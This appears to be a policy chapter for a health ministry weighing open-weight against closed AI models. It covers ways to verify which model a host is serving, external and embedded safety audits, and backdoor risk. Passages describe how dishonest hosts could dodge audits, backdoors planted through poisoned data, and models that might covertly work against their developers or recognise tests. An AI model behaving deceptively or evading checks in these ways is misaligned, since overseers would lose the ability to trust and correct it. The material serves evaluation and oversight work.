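### Comparing a host's answers with a reference copy

If the ministry can't afford the machines for a large model, it will probably rent one from a host. Some sellers misstate which model they provide. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models offered by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. One supposed Gemini model scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Most of the models were closed and the resellers were unofficial, so the failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary hosts of open models. But the results show why a buyer might want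 to verify which model a host is running.

With an open model, the buyer or an auditor can run a reference copy and compare it with the host's. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for whether a host secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The test needs only the text of the answers.

1. The auditor sends the host 200 ordinary prompts, one at a time.
2. The reference copy calculates how probable it would have found each token in the host's answers.
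3. The auditor gives each answer a score, z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ². Here s is the surprisal of a token, −log p, while H and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the reference model would expect at that point. The sums run over all the tokens in the answer.
4. Honest hosts use different temperatures and other settings, which shift the scores of all their answers. The auditor finds the temperature that brings the total of the scores closest to zero.
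5. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than an honest host would produce, the host fails.

Mei and colleagues set the limit by running the reference model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The limit was five to eight answers out of 200, depending on the model and answer length. When they tried the test on 26 real hosts that appeared honest, it wrongly failed the worst-affected host 6.9% of the time. The table shows how often the test caught a simulated host that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but sent 10% of requests to something else.

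| What answered 10% of requests | 200 short answers | 400 short answers | 200 longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 98% | 99% |
| The previous version, Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% |
| The previous version, from the developer's own platform | 42% | 71% | 0% |

A weak test can still be useful if the ministry repeats it. A monthly test that catches a persistent substitution a third of the time has a better than 99% chance of catching it at least once in a year, if it uses fresh prompts. But an honest host would have a 35% chance of failing at least once in that year at a false-alarm rate of 3.5%, the highest for short answers from Qwen hosts. The ministry should therefore run a larger test after a failure before it cancels a contract. Repetition doesn't help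 with the case in the last row of the table, where longer answers from the previous version looked normal.

When the answers were short, the test also passed hosts running four-bit copies. A host that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with longer ones. That host may have the right weights, but a buyer would still want to know that its set-up differs from the one the laboratories tested.

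Each audit cost less than $0.16 in host fees and took two to eight minutes on one chip. The audited models had 27 and 31 billion weights. A reference copy of Kimi K3 would need a much larger machine, but several buyers could share a laboratory's copy because the test takes so little time.

An earlier method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), compares each answer with many from the reference copy. It can expose a host that has replaced the model completely. When Mei and colleagues adjusted it to tolerate the same range of settings that honest hosts use, it never detected a 10% substitution in 200 requests. Because they were adapting a rival method, the comparison may understate its performance.

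### Replaying the host's random choices

In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues propose a stricter check, based on the random numbers that serving software uses to pick tokens. If the host and the auditor start from the same random seed, they should nearly always choose the same token, and in the paper's experiments they agreed on more than 98%. Where the choices differ, the auditor measures how far the host's token was from being chosen in the auditor's calculation. Small gaps suggest rounding, while frequent large ones suggest different weights or settings.

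This method separated four-bit copies from unaltered ones almost perfectly after 300 tokens, about the length of a one-page letter. Subtler changes took several thousand tokens to detect. The auditor can check a finished answer faster than the host produced it, because the reference copy can process all the tokens at once.

The host has to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how it picks tokens, except at temperature zero, where the choice isn't random. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used temperature zero to examine five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Two gave results consistent with their advertised precision. The other three differed more from the reference, but at least two of them were using an older chat template, which may account for much of the difference.

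A dishonest host could pass this check by using the right model only for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all others. It could also give better service to accounts it recognises as auditors'. The ministry should therefore send its test prompts from its usual account, mixed in with its ordinary work.

### A developer's test of its hosts

Developers also have a reason to check hosts, because customers may blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI received complaints about poor benchmark results after it released Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot attributes a significant portion of the cases to wrong settings for choosing tokens. It also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Karvonen and colleagues cite results from an earlier version of Moonshot's test, in which some hosts' tool calls were only 61 to 72%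 similar to the reference.

Moonshot's current Vendor Verifier first checks that a host enforces the right settings. It then runs five tests that tend to expose particular faults. Two test image handling, one is a mathematics exam with very long answers, one tests tool calls, and one tests programming. The mathematics exam can reveal damage from quantisation that shorter tests miss. Moonshot publishes its own service's scores for comparison, such as 98.4% on the mathematics exam. The programming test is not public.

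The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, or 240 chip-hours. Moonshot gives no rate of false alarms or missed faults. The verifier measures whether a host gets good results, so a different model with similar abilities might pass. It also uses Moonshot's service as the standard, so a passing result would not help a ministry that suspects Moonshot itself of planting a backdoor.

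### Proof from hardware or mathematics

Attestation, in which a protected part of a chip signs hashes, can document both how a developer trained a model and what a host is running. The ministry would compare the hashes of the loaded software and weights with those in the laboratories' reports. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of a meeting on verifying AI systems, describes this as possible with current processors and some AI chips.

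As with training, the ministry would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, including its handling of the secret keys. According to the summary, these chips offer limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access. A host has physical access to its own servers. Current systems are also typically impractical for models whose weights take up several terabytes, according to the summary, which gives no figures for the cost or the loss of speed. An attestation report covers only what runs inside the protected area, so a filter or system prompt that the host adds elsewhere could still change the answers.

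A zero-knowledge proof of each answer would remove the need to trust the chip, but such proofs are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. At that rate, proving a 300-token summary would take about nine days. According to FAR.AI's summary, researchers have been making these proofs faster, and real-time proofs for leading models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

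| Way to check a host | Does the auditor need a reference copy? | What the buyer still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison | Yes | The host treats test prompts like any others, and a substitute would look different |
| Replay with a shared seed | Yes | The host discloses how it picks tokens |
| Developer's benchmark tests | No | The developer's own service is a sound standard |
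| Attestation | No | The chip is genuine and nobody has broken into it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | The proof system is sound and covers the whole calculation |

### Tests that the public can replay

All these methods check the model in use, but the record of the original audit may also need checking, since an outsider usually can't tell whether a published transcript is complete or which model produced it. As a remedy, Audrey Tang, a former digital minister of Taiwan, proposed in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (August 2026) that outsiders be able to replay the tests behind a safety case, a developer's argument that a system is safe enough to release.

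Under the proposal, a company would include a hash in the name of each model version it deploys and run the model so that the same input always gives the same output. It would run its safety tests inside secure hardware, which would record the complete transcripts and the hashes of the inputs. It would also deposit a copy of the model with a third party, which would release it on a schedule fixed in advance. Anyone could then check the old transcripts against the model. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the deposited model had produced particular outputs.

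Tang's proposal is mainly for companies that withhold their weights. With an open model, the public already has the weights and can rerun a test immediately. The second step would still help the ministry, because a secure record would make it harder for a laboratory to delete an embarrassing answer. A laboratory could still run the whole test five times and publish the best run, unless it had to register each run beforehand.

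Identical replay also takes some effort. Karvonen and colleagues explain that special software can remove the effect of batch size, but only if the model, the serving program and the type of chip stay the same. Replay across different types of chip would need something like Gensyn's RepOps, which is slower. For most purposes, the laboratories could instead publish failure rates and let others check whether they get similar ones.

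In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong of Tsinghua University suggests keeping such records after release too, in tamper-evident logs of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. These logs would help the ministry investigate a bad summary months later, when the host might have changed its software.

### When a changed model needs a new audit

Repeating the whole audit after every small change would be expensive, and people would soon stop doing it. It is more practical to repeat only the parts whose results the change could have affected. Test results depend on everything that shapes an answer, including the system prompt and filters, while the results of a search of the weights depend mainly on the weights. To apply this rule, the ministry needs a list of the hashes, serving software, chat template, system prompt, settings, filters and tools that the laboratories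 used.

If the ministry replaces the audited file with a quantised copy, every weight may have changed slightly, so the laboratories should repeat the behavioural tests and any automatic scan for backdoors. They can run 300 real letters through both versions and compare the summaries. If no summary goes from acceptable to unacceptable, the ministry can be 95% confident that the change causes new failures on fewer than about 1% of similar letters.

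If the ministry quantised the audited file with a public program that always gives the same output, a laboratory can repeat the conversion and check that the hashes match. If they do, rounding is the only change. If a stranger made the quantised copy and nobody can reproduce it, the stranger could have altered anything, so the ministry should treat it as a new model.

A fine-tuned copy needs a new audit of everything the ministry relies on, including refusals and hidden behaviour. Some of the work is easier the second time, because the ministry has the new training data and the laboratories can screen it for planted examples. They can also subtract the audited weights from the new ones to see what changed, though this won't reveal a backdoor that the original audit missed.

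A new system prompt doesn't change the weights, so the earlier search of them still counts. The laboratories do need to repeat the tests on letters with the new prompt, and check any tools or permissions that came with it. A spelling correction might need only a few dozen test letters. An instruction to "keep summaries brief and leave out minor complaints" would need a full set, because it could produce the same fault that the ministry feared from a backdoor.

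## Relying on one vendor instead

The health ministry could skip most of this checking by renting a closed model from a single vendor. It would send its letters to the vendor and rely on the vendor's own testing, backed by a contract and perhaps by outside assessors the vendor had given access. A ministry with few technical staff might sensibly prefer this.

### What a vendor can do for its customers

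A vendor has the training data, checkpoints and logs that auditors of an open-weight model usually lack, and it employs the people who decided how to train the model. If a rogue employee had added examples to the fine-tuning data to create the backdoor the ministry fears, the vendor could search the data for them, and an honest vendor would want to.

A vendor can also watch its model in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a period of limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, paused access, and used what it had learned to build new tests. Outside laboratories see only the answers to their own prompts. A vendor that handles ten million requests a day would meet a one-in-a-million fault about ten times a day, although a person or a monitoring program would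 still have to recognise it.

A vendor can combine monitoring with other protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists isolated computers for models still in research, close monitoring of models its own staff use, and safeguards against misuse after release. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published two months earlier, includes six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour the company had seen in the previous six months. The developer of an open model can publish such reports too, but it can't monitor the copies running on other people's machines.

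A vendor that finds a fault can repair or withdraw the model for every customer at once. With an open model, each user has to hear about the fault and install a new version, and some never will.

A buyer can also sue a vendor that breaks its contract. The vendor can promise confidentiality, a working service and compensation, whereas common open licences such as MIT's provide the software "as is" and disclaim liability. This would give the ministry only limited protection, because suppliers usually cap the damages they will pay, and a patient whose complaint went unread might struggle to show that the model was at fault. A host or contractor that runs an open model for a fee can sign the same sort of contract, so a buyer can get legal recourse from a paid supplier whether or not the weights are secret.

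The law may widen the gap a little. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for it. Lawyers could dispute whether the exemption covers a weights file from a large AI company.

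Public authorities can put pressure on a vendor as well. According to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from OpenAI before they allowed it to restructure. The campaigners think the most important one requires directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions on safety and security. An official in the ministry's own country has no such power over a foreign developer, whether its models are open or closed.

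### The same powers as a risk to the customer

Nearly all of these advantages depend on the vendor's honesty, and the vendor is usually the main source of evidence about its own conduct. State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026) complains that OpenAI rated one of its models a critical cyber risk using a framework it had written, a benchmark it had built and an evaluation it had run. (A SOC 2 report is an outside accountant's examination of the controls at a service company.) OpenAI was at least reporting a danger, which is more believable than a vendor's claim that its model poses none, though a "critical" rating also advertises how capable the model is.

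A vendor can also change the model without telling anyone. The ministry might test the model on 300 letters in March and be using a different one in May. The vendor could even serve one customer a different model from everyone else's.

Monitoring by the vendor would conflict with the ministry's wish to keep medical records in the building, because the vendor would have to read the complaints to notice that the model plays them down. The ministry could negotiate a contract under which the vendor keeps and reads nothing, but it would then lose much of the benefit of monitoring.

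The vendor's government can also interfere. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until July 1. A ministry that receives ten million letters a year would get more than half a million in those 19 days. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in October 2026 by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, recounts the withdrawal. It argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order from June had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

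A second dispute concerned the vendor's power over its models. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the American military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

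The case is poor evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a customer. A federal court in California had found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. But the argument applies to every vendor, because a company that can repair a model remotely can also restrict or alter it. A foreign ministry has more reason to worry about this than the Pentagon does, because the ministry has no say over the vendor or the vendor's government.

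### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues argue that a vendor can't settle such doubts just by publishing more about its models. Some details should stay secret, such as how the vendor protects its weights from theft, and others mean little to non-experts. Outsiders who read only what a vendor chooses to release also can't tell whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

Brundage and colleagues propose giving independent auditors access to non-public information about the whole company. Auditors could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. They would give the full report to the board, and in some cases to a regulator, and publish a shorter version. The researchers warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws conclusions about the whole. For example, testing a released product would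 not reveal harm done by a model that the company uses only internally.

Since audits differ in depth, they propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence a report deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly one system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all advanced AI |
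| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Take fewer things for granted and cover more of the company's systems and decisions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit of an open-weight model doesn't fit neatly on this scale. The ministry's three laboratories can examine the model's internals as freely as any invited auditor, but they know less about the company than even an AAL-1 auditor might. The ministry would want an audit at AAL-4, the top level, because lower levels can't rule out the kind of deception a vendor would be practising if it had planted a loyalty in the model, but nobody can yet provide one.

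Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, especially for health and defence. The ministry could therefore make its contract conditional on an outside audit at a stated level, but a small country might not be an important enough customer to insist on one.

Vendors describe a more modest role for outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading AI companies, treats it as a complement to its members' own assessments of what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate. The Forum says developers "may engage" outsiders where appropriate, at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Under this approach, the developer decides how much an auditor sees, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues want to limit.

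### OpenAI lets assessors in

OpenAI says that since GPT-4, outside partners have run their own evaluations in risky areas, reviewed its methods, and had specialists try the models on real tasks in their fields. But in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research observes that evaluators across the industry often got only the finished model, shortly before its release. It argues that the problem behind the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. These tests also miss weaknesses in a developer's monitoring and procedures, and models may recognise them as tests.

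These arguments also count against relying on an audit of a published weights file, because that file is a finished model. They matter less to a buyer who wants to know how the finished model summarises letters than to a government worried about accidents inside the developer's offices. Apollo Research has a stake in them, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator, an outside group that works within the company.

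After the break-in, Anthropic pledged to admit such evaluators, and on September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" as well. Ten days later, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

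A longer document published the same day explained what OpenAI wanted from assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports two definitions on which the scheme depends. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence, with its conditions and limits stated. A safety case combines such claims into one argument and must state the remaining risk.

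Assessors would work in four areas. They would check the safety cases and ask whether training rewards deception. They would attack the safeguards, with what OpenAI calls grey-box access. They would review OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and they would investigate serious incidents. Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI предложила правила внешнего аудита безопасности своих моделей*, lists the seven principles for this work:

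1. The parties agree the scope in advance and record the safety claims.
2. Assessors get access in proportion to the task, within limits that protect intellectual property.
3. Their methods are transparent.
4. They have proven expertise and independence.
5. They protect confidential information.
6. They give practical advice on fixing weaknesses.
7. They publish responsibly.

Under the last principle, a developer would get time to fix a problem before publication and could request redactions. A delay is reasonable when a report describes how to bypass a safeguard, but harder to justify when a finding merely embarrasses the company. The value of the principles depends on how the parties distinguish between these cases.

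On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and on the terms from OpenAI and Apollo Research quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
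|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | The model's internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
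| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |

The four assessors are mostly answering different questions, so for most of the claims a customer will have one outside opinion rather than several. Apollo Research and METR overlap somewhat, since both look for misbehaviour in training. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

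Transluce has published unusually clear terms for its agreement with OpenAI. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the reasoning those models write before they answer. They also get selected tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for further access. Transluce controls the conclusions of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential material. The agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, so readers can't infer anything about those models from their absence in the public report.

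Two safeguards make these limits less damaging. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will know whether it found nothing or was unable to look. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research has similar rights. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it separately, but it can reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can't demand a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable.

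Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would probably make employees hesitant to report problems.

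OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Even this limited access is much more than most developers of open models offer, since they publish the weights but don't let outside assessors into their offices.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

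Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo Research disagreed about what the arrangement covered. In early December 2026, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and accused Meinke of trying to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking. Faisal (2026) quotes both statements in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*.

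The public wording partly supports each side. OpenAI had promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", and that plural is hard to reconcile with access to a single model. But "selected" lets OpenAI choose what to share, and the promise covered only the first of two stages, which fits Chen's reference to "initial" access.

It is easier to judge whether one part of one model's training would be enough. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out four subjects: training, evaluations, internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would give it away. Evidence from one part of one training run can't answer the question about internal use. Nightingale concluded that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo Research was supposed to assess. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds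 that Apollo Research had said earlier that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. (Nightingale is Von Arx's group, so its memo and the criticism in November count as one voice.)

Customers learned of the disagreement because Apollo Research had insisted on the right to describe its working conditions. It had warned in September, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that embedded evaluations might accomplish little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. An auditor of open weights can also run short of money or be ignored, but no developer can change the auditor's assignment halfway through.

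### Openness and the number of auditors

Open and closed models can each have one outside auditor or several, so comparing "open models with many auditors" with "closed models with one vendor" changes two things at once. The audit of Kimi K3 by one researcher at Anzen Research is an example of an open model with a single auditor, and OpenAI's pilot is roughly a case of a closed model with several.

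With open weights, outsiders can reproduce a finding, critics can investigate without an invitation, and the buyer can keep a copy that does not change. These benefits hold even if only one laboratory has examined the model. Having several auditors protects against one that is careless, bribed or short of ideas, for closed models as well as open ones, as long as the auditors look for the same fault in different ways.

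Access to a model's training record depends on the developer, not on whether the weights are open or how many auditors there are. A vendor can grant it in confidence to any number of auditors, and the developer of a fully open model grants it to everyone, but most open-weight developers grant it to no one.

An invented example shows how these features combine. Suppose that, before any audit, there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden fault. An auditor with only the weights finds 30% of such faults, and one who can also read the training record finds 70%. The vendor's invited auditors see the record, but in a quarter of cases the relevant evidence is outside the agreed scope, so none of them can find the fault. Apart from this, whether one auditor misses a fault doesn't depend on whether the others do.

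| Arrangement | Chance of a fault after one clean report | After three | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, no training record | 3.6% | 1.8% | 0.15% |
| Closed model, invited auditors | 2.4% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Fully open model | 1.6% | 0.14% | Under 0.001% |

With one auditor or three, the closed model does better than the ordinary open one, because what the auditors can read matters more than who invited them. Adding more auditors soon stops helping the closed model, since they all work within the same limits. In reality it would stop helping the open models too, because auditors of open weights share blind spots, so the last column is too optimistic for both open models.

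The example also assumes that the vendor leaves out the crucial evidence by accident, but a vendor that had planted the fault would do so on purpose. If the evidence were out of reach in 80% of cases instead of 25%, three clean reports would reduce the chance of a fault from 5% to only 4.1%. Invited audits are therefore good at finding a vendor's honest mistakes but much weaker at detecting deception.

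### Five things that can go wrong

Open weights have a real but limited advantage when the developer itself has planted a loyalty in the model. Hostile laboratories can search the weights, and the developer can't withdraw them once the search starts. Experiments with planted loyalties have shown that such searches may still find nothing. If a single employee planted the loyalty, or a stranger did so by poisoning a web page, an honest vendor may have the advantage, because it can search its own training data and has a strong reason to.

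The choice between open and closed models matters much less for ordinary errors, such as a summary that omits a patient's allergy. The ministry can run real letters through either kind of model and count the errors, provided it may send the letters to the vendor. A vendor's best model may make fewer errors than an open one. Testing by several laboratories helps if they try different kinds of letters, and a vendor with many hospitals as customers may hear about an error before the ministry encounters it.

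Open weights do worst on misuse by others, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. If auditors discover after release that a model gives useful help with attacks, they can only warn network defenders, and catalogues can only stop listing the file. If the British and American institutes had found something much worse in their early test of Kimi K3, Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, but it could not have done so a week later.

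A vendor can close an attacker's account, add a filter or withdraw the model. How much this protects the public depends on what else attackers can use. If open models follow four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, as AISI estimated, withholding the weights of a dangerous model gives defenders roughly that long to prepare, which can be valuable if they use the time. This matters little to the ministry's own choice, since criminals will have the open model whether or not the ministry uses it to summarise letters.

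When a vendor updates its model, customers receive the repairs without effort, but they also receive any new faults, and an audit of last month's version may no longer apply. A downloaded model keeps its known faults until the ministry replaces it, which the ministry can do when it chooses and after testing the replacement on its own letters. An organisation with competent technicians will often prefer a downloaded model, while one that never updates anything is probably safer with a vendor.

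A downloaded model clearly offers better protection against loss of access, because an export order aimed at the developer cannot switch off a copy in the ministry's basement. The ministry would still need chips, repairs and staff, however, and its own government could ban the model. If the ministry rents the open model from a host, that host can also fail or be ordered to stop service, but the ministry can move the same model to another host. A ministry that prefers a vendor could keep an audited open model on standby and test it occasionally, so that 19 days without the vendor would lead to poorer summaries rather than a backlog.

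### Who argues for openness, and who doubts it

Ai2, which publishes its data and checkpoints along with the weights, argues most strongly for openness. It is a non-profit, but its funding depends on people wanting open models. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised it $152 million in support, and Nvidia sells chips to the people who run open models.

Companies that benefit from open weights have made a broader case for openness. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which Mozilla published in 2023, accepts that open models carry risks but argues that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then at Meta, which was giving away its Llama models, and Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models. Scrutiny has since exposed some kinds of faults much better than others, and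 the statement's general claim is too simple to cover a backdoor that no available method can find.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that openness matters as much as its supporters think. In a 2025 interview on the Big Technology podcast, he called it a "red herring" because nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code, and somebody still has to pay for the machines to run a large model. Both points are correct, but researchers can do a good deal with weights they can't read, and a buyer who can choose among hosts is less exposed than one with a single supplier. According to Apollo Research, Amodei was also among the company leaders who called in September 2026 for slower development of the most advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Under that proposal, Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, would submit to more outside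 examination than it does now without releasing its weights.
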